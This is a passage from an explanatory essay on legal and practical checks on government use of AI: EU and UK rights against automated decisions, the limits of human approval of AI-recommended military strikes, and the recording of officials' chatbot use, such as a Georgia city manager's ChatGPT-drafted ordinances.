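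Administrative Law Matters says public tribunals should heed the same warning. It generally supports using AI in public administration and has argued that AI could help people write clearer, better-justified reasons than they would alone. It also raises a difficulty that the ruling leaves open. Decision-makers may copy passages from the parties' submissions, so an invented case in a decision could come from a lawyer's chatbot. A judge who copied it without checking would have been careless but wouldn't have handed the decision to a machine.

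### European rights against automated decisions

European Union law gives people some rights that don't depend on finding an invented source. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

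In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having a person carry out the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it kept the weights secret and said the bank had made the decision.

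The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency that could would claim it had made no decision.

The Court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That suggests looking at how often people depart from the machine's output, a factor that also counted against the government in the NEH case. A "high risk" score probably counts as the decision if caseworkers stop benefits for nearly everyone who gets one, but probably doesn't if they investigate first and clear most of those people.

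In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

But Article 22 covers only decisions about individual people. It would not help a whaling museum that lost its grant, or a body like Industry Wales. A government can also pass a law authorising automated decisions, as long as the law includes safeguards.

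Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions where a human made the final decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed "high-risk" system, such as one that assesses eligibility for public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires human oversight of these systems, though the EU has postponed that duty.

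An explanation doesn't overturn the refusal, but it may give the person grounds to challenge it under another law. The explanation could also be a rationale produced after the fact, especially if the ministry just asks its chatbot why it recommended refusal. To describe the system's role honestly, the ministry would have to change the input and see whether the output changes.

### British rules on delegation and reasons

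Under British law, a person to whom Parliament gives a power must generally use it herself. Ministers cannot personally make every decision the law assigns to them, so *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) allows officials in a minister's department to decide in her name, while she remains answerable to Parliament. A chatbot is not an official, and a court would probably not extend this rule to one. But Parliament can authorise a machine to decide. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

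A minister may take advice from almost anyone, and presumably from software, but she mustn't let her adviser make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), which is unrelated to Israel's Lavender system, the housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. A judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The same argument should work against an official who always follows a risk score. It would often be hard to prove that she let the score decide, since she can say that she considered it and agreed with it.

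The UK has no general rule that public bodies must give reasons for their decisions, but many statutes require them to, and courts often require it as a matter of fairness. In *ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set the minimum time they would serve.

Reasons can be short, but they must be intelligible and address the main points in dispute. Courts are wary of new reasons that an authority produces after someone has sued. If a housing officer turns down an applicant and has a chatbot write better grounds once the applicant complains, a judge may well disregard them.

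A duty to give reasons also makes the official think. If a housing officer can't explain why she is about to refuse an applicant, she may realise that she shouldn't. A chatbot can write an adequate explanation before she realises this. Courts that look only at the quality of the reasons will then find fewer faults, even if officials have become more careless.

### What can a citizen challenge?

These laws let people attack the output itself, the official's reliance on it, or the reasons for the decision.

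| Law | What a person can challenge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US constitutional rights | The output, once the government adopts it | It is hard to prove discrimination if the criterion is hidden |
| US "arbitrary and capricious" rule | The reasons, and whether the record supports them | Courts accept any reasonable choice |
| Quebec ruling on the arbitrator | The reliance, if AI replaced the decision-maker | Someone has to notice signs of AI use |
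| GDPR Article 22 | The reliance, if the decision was automated or drew strongly on a score | It covers only individuals, and a law can authorise automation |
| AI Act Article 86 | Nothing directly, but a person can demand an explanation | It covers only listed uses |
| UK delegation rules | The reliance, if the official let the machine decide | An official can say that she agreed with it |
| UK duty to give reasons | The reasons | The duty doesn't apply to every decision |

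Under most of these laws, an error in the output does not decide the case by itself. If a program wrongly scores a benefits claimant as a fraud risk, she may have a better chance of showing that the caseworker never looked at her file, or gave a reason that the file contradicts, than of proving a fault in the software. She can make either argument about the caseworker without understanding how the score works.

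She does need to know that there was a score, or at least that something is wrong with the stated reason. The NEH's cancellation letters gave no sign that ChatGPT had been used, and the scholars learned how Fox had used it only because they sued and the judge forced the government to hand over its files. In Quebec, people discovered the use of AI because it had made something up, as it had with the football match in the West Midlands Police case.

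## Is a human's approval enough?

American officials usually answer worries about AI in targeting by pointing to the person who approves the strike. On 30 April 2026, Senator Jacky Rosen asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether there would always be a "human in the loop" when the military used AI for lethal targeting. According to the transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), Hegseth complained about Anthropic, then replied, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." Rosen kept asking. When the chairman, Roger Wicker, suggested that the answer was yes, Hegseth said, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely," and added that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

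Rosen asked what would always happen, but Hegseth mostly described current practice. Earlier in the hearing, he had told another senator that the Pentagon keeps humans in the loop when military decisions involve AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. President Trump had been firmer that month, telling Time magazine, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," according to Good Morning America (2026).

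A human's approval is a real check only if the person giving it could have spotted a bad recommendation and refused it. That person needs time, information, competence and the authority to refuse, and must not expect to be punished for refusing. Hegseth was probably right in the narrow sense that humans make the decisions, because accounts of the Maven Smart System describe people approving the strikes it proposes. In that sense, the Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target, and felt like "a stamp of approval", was also making decisions.

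The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The distinction is sensible, but a reviewer's signature doesn't show whether AI supported or controlled a particular strike. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation because she can't judge any of them, the software controls the result, even though its formal role is only to support her.

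### What a reviewer needs

More time doesn't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the recommendation against, though time gets most of the attention. The analyst in the Alder Dam example needed the farmer's letter, because she could have studied the low score all day and learned nothing from it. A targeting analyst likewise needs evidence from outside the software making the recommendation, such as a recent photograph or a call to somebody who knows the street.

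In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. By contrast, he said, it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. If an army replaces those planners with software, it loses most of these checks, even if it keeps the most visible one, a person's final approval.

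A competent reviewer knows when the software tends to fail. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A reviewer who knew only the average would not have known to ask for another image when there was snow. The software has probably improved a great deal since those tests.

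Somebody has to keep collecting such figures once a system is in use, and the Pentagon may not always do so. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects can't represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, but the staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The division that helps teach these principles was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by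 February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

Staff who specialise in protecting civilians could also supply information that targeting software lacks. At the April hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Hegseth why he had cut the division responsible for civilian protection by 90%. He replied, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the Pentagon had an "ironclad commitment" to do more than other countries to prevent civilian deaths. When Senator Mike Rounds then asked whether the Pentagon still had the resources to protect civilians, Hegseth said it had "every resource necessary".

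Even when a reviewer's job description gives her the authority to refuse a recommendation, that authority is easy to undermine. If accepting takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a call to a colonel, a tired reviewer will soon come to prefer accepting, even if nobody ever criticises her for refusing. Promotion decisions could have the same effect if her superiors count approved targets but not prevented mistakes.

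The share of recommendations that reviewers refuse is hard to interpret on its own, because a low share could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A better test would be to insert some recommendations known to be wrong, count how many the reviewers catch, and block the rest before anyone can act on them. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. Officials who say that humans make the decisions could then also report how often those humans catch mistakes.

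### A thousand approvals in a day

Two simple calculations show what human approval can and can't do. Their assumptions are invented for illustration, and neither calculation measures a real operation.

If 1,000 recommendations pass through a single queue in 24 hours, and one team reviews them one at a time without stopping, it has about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each. If the teams must reject two candidates for every one they approve, and still have to approve 1,000, both times fall by two-thirds.

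The United States said that it struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Planners had probably examined many of them long before the war, and different headquarters could have worked at the same time, so the average of about one strike every 86 seconds doesn't show how long each target was reviewed. The pace also slowed. Senator Mark Kelly told Hegseth at the April hearing that the total had passed 13,000 by 8 April, an average of about 325 a day.

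Having one person review each of 1,000 recommendations for half an hour would take 500 hours, which 63 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. Half an hour may not be enough for a crowded apartment block, and trained analysts are scarce. Still, 63 reviewers is a modest number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. If reviewers have only a minute or two for each target over a long campaign, their commanders have probably chosen to give them so little time.

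The second calculation concerns errors. If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those 20 errors, ten remain. The table also assumes that reviewers mistakenly refuse 5% of the sound recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Sound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20 | 980 |
| Refused | 10 | 49 |
| Approved | 10 | 931 |

The review has prevented ten wrongful strikes. But a commander who looks only at the refusals will find that 49 of the 59 were mistaken. He may decide that his reviewers are too timid, even though the reviews are working as they should, and press them to refuse less often. If they do, they will also catch fewer errors.

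How much time reviewers have also affects how many of them catch errors, so the two calculations aren't really separate. Nobody outside these armed forces knows the true error rate, how many errors reviewers catch, or how quickly that number falls as the pace rises.

### What the rules require

The main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The new text was due in early September, so anyone citing the directive now should check which version they have.

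The 2023 text requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to a Pentagon official who spoke to Lyngaas, the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version didn't require a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Anyone proposing an autonomous weapon had to put it through a demanding review by senior officials unless it qualified for an exemption. Breaking Defense reported that under both versions the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need".

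Hegseth's promise to follow the law was therefore weaker than the "yes" Wicker offered him. The directive is also departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

More importantly, the directive is about weapons. It covers some functions that help an operator find and rank targets, but only as parts of a weapon system, and a planning platform that proposes targets for many weapons doesn't clearly count as one. CSIS argues that the military should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would instead make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change",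 which suggests that the present directive does little about decision support.

The laws of war regulate attacks whatever tools an army uses. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

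What is feasible depends on the circumstances. An officer who has two minutes before a launcher fires can't be expected to do as much as one who has watched a warehouse for a week. The duty also falls on planners, so a careful final review doesn't satisfy it if the people who prepared the file never checked whether their information was out of date.

At a Senate hearing, a Pentagon official named Marks told Senator Kelly that every system the department buys must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly replied that he wasn't sure that law had dealt with the issue, according to a transcript from his office. Both had a point, because the duty to verify a target still applies when software proposes it, but no treaty specifies how much time a reviewer needs or whether she may rely on a score she can't explain.

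The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and restrict the rest. It hasn't asked for a similar ban on decision-support software. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), it accepted that gathering more information faster could help commanders obey the law and protect civilians, but warned that such software could also lead them into unlawful attacks. It says these tools should help people decide without replacing them, and that people must still make the legal judgements, at a pace that leaves room for deliberation. A commander can't meet that last condition just by having a person give final approval.

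In civilian government, the most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires suppliers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

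These articles cover information, competence and authority quite well, but they set no minimum time for a review and don't expressly protect a caseworker whose manager dislikes her refusals. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a European version of Maven. The duties have not started yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing claims for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

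Several American senators have proposed rules for the military that go further than the directive. Adam Schiff's bill would make operators assess whether an output complies with the law, Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review, and Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained people. Just Security compared the bills and found that nearly all rely on human control but none fully defines it. They leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and whether her control is meaningful if she approves only the final output.

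### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that either bar fully automated decisions or require people to keep some discretion over the software's recommendations. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often fail to notice bad advice, and when they override the software, they may make the decision worse.

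Green's second argument is that human oversight is harmful as well as useless, because it gives governments a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject. A ministry could never defend letting a flawed risk score cut off people's benefits, but it can defend letting the score "inform" a caseworker. If something then goes wrong, the caseworker is easy to blame, and the officials who bought the score are harder to hold accountable.

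Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that one is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after a democratic body approved it.

One reply is that imperfect review still catches errors. Even the students in Skitka's experiment resisted about a third of the automated aid's wrong instructions. Human approval also makes a named person responsible, so an inquiry can question her about what she knew. If the software acted alone, the inquiry would have to start with the supplier and the procurement file.

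The reply is convincing about a system that is already in use, where removing the reviewers would leave 20 errors instead of ten. But Green is mainly concerned with whether anyone should have introduced the system, and reviewers can lead to more errors if they make an army willing to rely on the software more often. Suppose that without reviewers, a cautious army would have acted on only the 200 recommendations that were easiest to defend. At the same 2% error rate, that makes four errors. With reviewers, the army feels safe enough to act on 1,000. The reviewers catch ten of the 20 errors, but the army still makes more than twice as many wrongful strikes as it would have made without them.

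Whether this happens depends on what the army would have done otherwise. It might have used the software on all 1,000 anyway, or relied on human planners who made more mistakes. Green's argument is stronger when officials cite the reviewer as their reason for adopting a tool than when they would have adopted it regardless.

A signature only partly settles who is responsible. An inquiry can use it to decide whom to question first, but it doesn't make the signer blameworthy if she had only 86 seconds to decide and no evidence besides the AI's output. In that case, it may even help the people who set the pace by drawing attention away from them.

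### Alternatives to a single approval

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on these questions called *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) in Military Times. None came from the Pentagon or its suppliers, who might have argued that reviewers do better than the critics fear. The commission cannot pass legislation, so the hearing could only put pressure on the committees that can.

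Two weeks later, Hegseth told troops at Quantico that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was announcing a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, not discussing the approval of strikes, but the same concern is the main objection to the first alternative, a limit on pace. If an enemy can act within minutes, an army that makes every reviewer wait half an hour may lose its own soldiers. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, put it more mildly, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities.

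A limit on how many recommendations each reviewer handles per shift would answer much of this objection, because an army that wants more strikes could assign more reviewers. The limit would need an exception for targets that are about to fire. Commanders might apply that exception to nearly every target, so somebody would have to check afterwards how often they had used it. The limit would also give reviewers time to think about each recommendation, but a bored reviewer could let that time pass without thinking.

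Another possibility is a second reviewer. Article 14 already requires this for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. In the invented example, a second reviewer who also catches half the errors, independently of the first, would cut the remaining ten to five. If she looks at the same screen and tends to miss the same errors, she might not catch any. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a display, made as many errors as students working alone. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the recommendation or her colleague's verdict.

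Doing this for every recommendation would double the work. Gillibrand's proposal to further review uncertain outputs would take less work, but it would miss any error in outputs the software rated as high-confidence. Also reviewing a random sample of those outputs would catch some of those errors.

Offices could also require reasons for accepting a recommendation. Many organisations ask staff to explain themselves only when they overrule the software, which makes agreeing easier. A reviewer could have to name one fact that supports the recommendation and did not come from the software. If she couldn't find one, she would know she was relying on the software alone. But she might paste in the same sentence every time, or ask a chatbot to write it. The rule would also be pointless at 86 seconds per case, so offices would need to limit the pace of reviews too.

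The simplest alternative is to ban a use of AI. The Senate committee's text would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It does not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets, so a president could still make the decision by relying on options that software had selected. A ban makes most sense for rare, irreversible decisions, where saving time matters less. An army would be much less willing to give up software that sorts thousands of satellite images a day, and banning it might protect nobody if tired analysts then missed more.

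Exceptions can also weaken a ban. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits. A revision that took effect in September 2026 kept this prohibition but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including the bans. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that he must document his reasons and can't waive the law itself. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He complained that there would be no independent review, no notice to the public and no expiry date.

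The department may rarely need the waiver, because the ban only covers relying "solely" on the software. An officer who glances at a file before following the software's recommendation to make an arrest can say he didn't rely on it alone. The ban would be harder to evade if he had to point to evidence that would have justified the arrest without the software.

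## What should be recorded about a decision that used AI?

An officer can show he had grounds for an arrest apart from the software's advice only if somebody recorded what he knew at the time. Such records are rare in the cases described so far. The government handed over DOGE's questions to ChatGPT only after a judge ordered it to complete its record, and West Midlands Police first told MPs that the invented match came from a Google search.

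### Kingsland's 1,974 chats

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, has shown what a nearly complete set of prompts can reveal. In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions they had used in writing laws. His article *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) reports that some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell sent the whole history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

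Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. In December 2025, after hearing talk of a possible data centre, Spell gave ChatGPT some draft regulations from DeKalb County and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for his city. He had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March, and one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had done it.

Because the prompts and the DeKalb draft still exist, a reader can trace where rules came from. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, the noise limits and a rule on recirculating cooling water came from DeKalb. The ordinance also mentioned a "Heavy Industrial" district that Kingsland reportedly doesn't have. It let the city manager approve alternatives to the cooling rule, a power that normally belongs to the council or its planning commission. Anyone who read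 only the final text might suspect Spell of quietly giving himself that power, but they can check the chats to see whether he asked for it.

In April 2026, the head of a local environmental group told Spell that the council had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell drafted a reply and asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The prompt doesn't prove that he thought the city had broken the law, since people who believe they are innocent also try not to sound guilty. He told Transformer that a hearing may not have been necessary, because the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. In May the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 and stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year.

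When Hsieh showed Spell that entire ordinances had come from ChatGPT, he answered that "every single ordinance does get human review". His chats allow a partial test of that claim. In October 2025 he asked in one sentence for an ordinance on backflow, where contaminated water runs back into the public supply. ChatGPT wrote one and offered a fully formatted version, and 40 seconds later he replied "yes". He also said yes to a fee schedule and a staff guide. The whole conversation took three minutes, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, and the council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later.

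At a normal reading speed, Spell could have read about 170 words in those 40 seconds, so he was accepting offers faster than he could study the drafts. But the chats don't show what anybody read in the following two weeks. Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, said he read the ordinance before it went to the council. He didn't recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he said the $25 annual charge for registering each device was meant to be paid only once. Spell's claim is therefore probably true of this ordinance, but the human who reviewed it missed a mistake that would have charged residents every year. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know who read which draft and what they changed.

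Some choices may have had no reason behind them that could be recorded. Another ordinance kept small homes at least 152 metres from existing single-family developments, and Spell couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. Asked why a resolution that suspended apartment building contained a particular provision, he said that Hsieh would have to ask GPT. ChatGPT would certainly give Hsieh a reason, but it would generate that reason only then, after the provision had been written.

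In Kingsland, the public learned all this because one official was unusually willing to share. Other cities have rules that would make such evidence routine. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to log each use of generative AI on a form, and to open an account just for city work so that public records stay separate from private ones.

### Requests for ministers' chats

One of the first British requests for chatbot records succeeded after a broader one was refused. In January 2025 somebody asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. DSIT's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the department withheld it. In March the department granted a narrower request, for only what he had typed and received as secretary of state, which is recorded in DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter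 Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Besides his question about podcasts, Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, The Independent reported.

People who asked about other ministers got much less, for several reasons. When asked about four of Kyle's junior colleagues, DSIT (2025) replied that it held the information but that releasing it would be a "grossly oppressive burden". The letter is hard to interpret because it says the searches had turned up material unrelated to Kyle's history, although the requester hadn't asked for Kyle's history. In *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025), DSIT told a requester who asked only about chats through government email accounts that it held nothing. In *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), it refused a request covering all UK ministers because it estimated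 that the search would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours' work.

Elsewhere, officials said they had nothing to release. The Department of Justice (Northern Ireland) (2025) held no record of its minister using a chatbot. The Scottish Government (2025) said its ministers had confirmed that they didn't use language models for government business. Its reply to a follow-up request, *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, added that logs showed no visits to ChatGPT from ministers' government-managed devices. The logs support what the ministers said, but officials keep them for only six months, and they wouldn't show visits from a private phone.

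By 2026 the UK government gave a similar answer. Tech.eu reported that neither Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both use chatbots personally. Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information, which Tech.eu also classed as personal use.

Ministers need some distinction between private and official use, because nobody should be able to demand a minister's questions about a rash or a family quarrel. But an AI minister's background research on AI is hard to regard as purely private, and Germany's digital minister gave a similar answer about chats in which he organised his thoughts. The UK's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes by the purpose of the use. According to its *Freedom of Information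 (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, if staff use AI for work, their prompts and the answers are subject to freedom-of-information law. If the tool keeps past chats, the authority must search them when a request covers them, and it should move official material into its own filing system.

The minister usually decides what her purpose was, so a reply that no official chats exist could mean that she never used a chatbot, that she used one on her own phone, or that she considered the question personal. A fairer test would be whether she would have asked the question if she hadn't held the office. Kyle's podcast prompt would clearly count as official under this test, since he began it by telling ChatGPT that he was secretary of state.

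Requests for ministers' own chats may also miss most of the relevant AI use. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that officials use a range of AI tools to support the work that ministers direct. The output then reaches the minister in a briefing, as Copilot's analysis did in Wales. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 departments said they kept no record of prompts entered into Redbox, the civil service's own chatbot. Jon Baines, the law firm's data-protection specialist, was surprised that the government couldn't retrieve them.

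### What governments already have to record

Several governments have rules on recording AI use, but most require a description of each system rather than an account of each decision.

| Rule | What someone has to record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Each tool's purpose, data, technology, risks and human oversight | The public, with exemptions |
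| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An impact assessment of each system, and documentation of its decisions | The public sees the assessment, and the department keeps the rest |
| Australian policy and guidance | A statement of how each agency uses AI; agencies should also consider recording decision-makers' reasoning | The public sees the statement |
| US Memorandum M-25-21 | A list of AI uses, and an impact assessment for each "high-impact" one | The public sees most of the list |
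| US federal records rules | AI material that qualifies as a federal record | Archivists, courts and, with exemptions, people who request it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Automatic logs from high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | The organisation using the system, and regulators on request |

The British standard has the clearest evidence of progress. The government announced in 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication might, for example, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system. The published records include the technology behind each tool and how officials manage its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. In May 2025,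 UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported that 36 records had been published over the previous few months, ten of them from devolved and local government. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* on the OECD's AI policy site.

That article also says the government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and relied on departments to find their own tools. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that officials evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Because the records describe tools, even a complete record for Copilot wouldn't show what officials asked it about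 Industry Wales.

Canada's 2019 directive goes further by requiring departments to document their automated systems' decisions and publish an assessment of each system. It also covers software that only assists an official. The published assessments show which departments have complied, but not how many systems nobody assessed.

*Accountability*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gives the most useful advice of any of these documents. It tells agencies to consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's own reasoning when a decision needs judgement. This advice is not binding, and agencies have struggled with simpler duties. Transparency statements became compulsory in February 2025, but a year later University of Sydney researchers found that many were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find,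 new report finds* (2026).

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Australian information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies whose governing laws allow automated decisions, and only four disclosed using them. The other 19 may never have used the power, but for 17 of them the public couldn't tell. One agency said it didn't use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both could be true if the calculator wasn't AI, which is why the commissioner wants agencies to disclose everything from simple calculators to machine learning. A statement about AI alone might have left out Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

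American agencies had until April 2026 to assess their high-impact AI uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. NASA's list showed that nobody had completed the independent review of its one high-impact use, though a spokesperson said the use had proper safeguards. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that Homeland Security had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

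Auditors found a similar gap at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Of five high-impact systems that help choose tax returns for scrutiny, two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, and four had no records of data-quality testing. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data, but managers said they hadn't made documenting the checks a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The staff may well have done good work, but a taxpayer who wants to challenge an audit, or a new manager who inherits the system, would have no records to confirm it.

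The US National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 on whether officials must keep their AI prompts. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported that the guidance offers no "one size fits all" approach, so a prompt may or may not qualify as a federal record. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, objected that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The question is becoming more pressing as agencies use AI to write rules. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported that critics worry this will make the rules harder to explain and defend.

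The EU's rules come closest to covering the individual case. Article 12 of the AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events relevant to risks and to how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no evidence of compliance yet.

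The Welsh Government released its review of Industry Wales about six months after announcing the closure. If Article 26 had applied and officials had kept Copilot's logs for only the six-month minimum, they could have deleted them before the public learned that Copilot was involved. Logs also record only what the system did, not why a caseworker agreed with it.

### Reasons written by the machine

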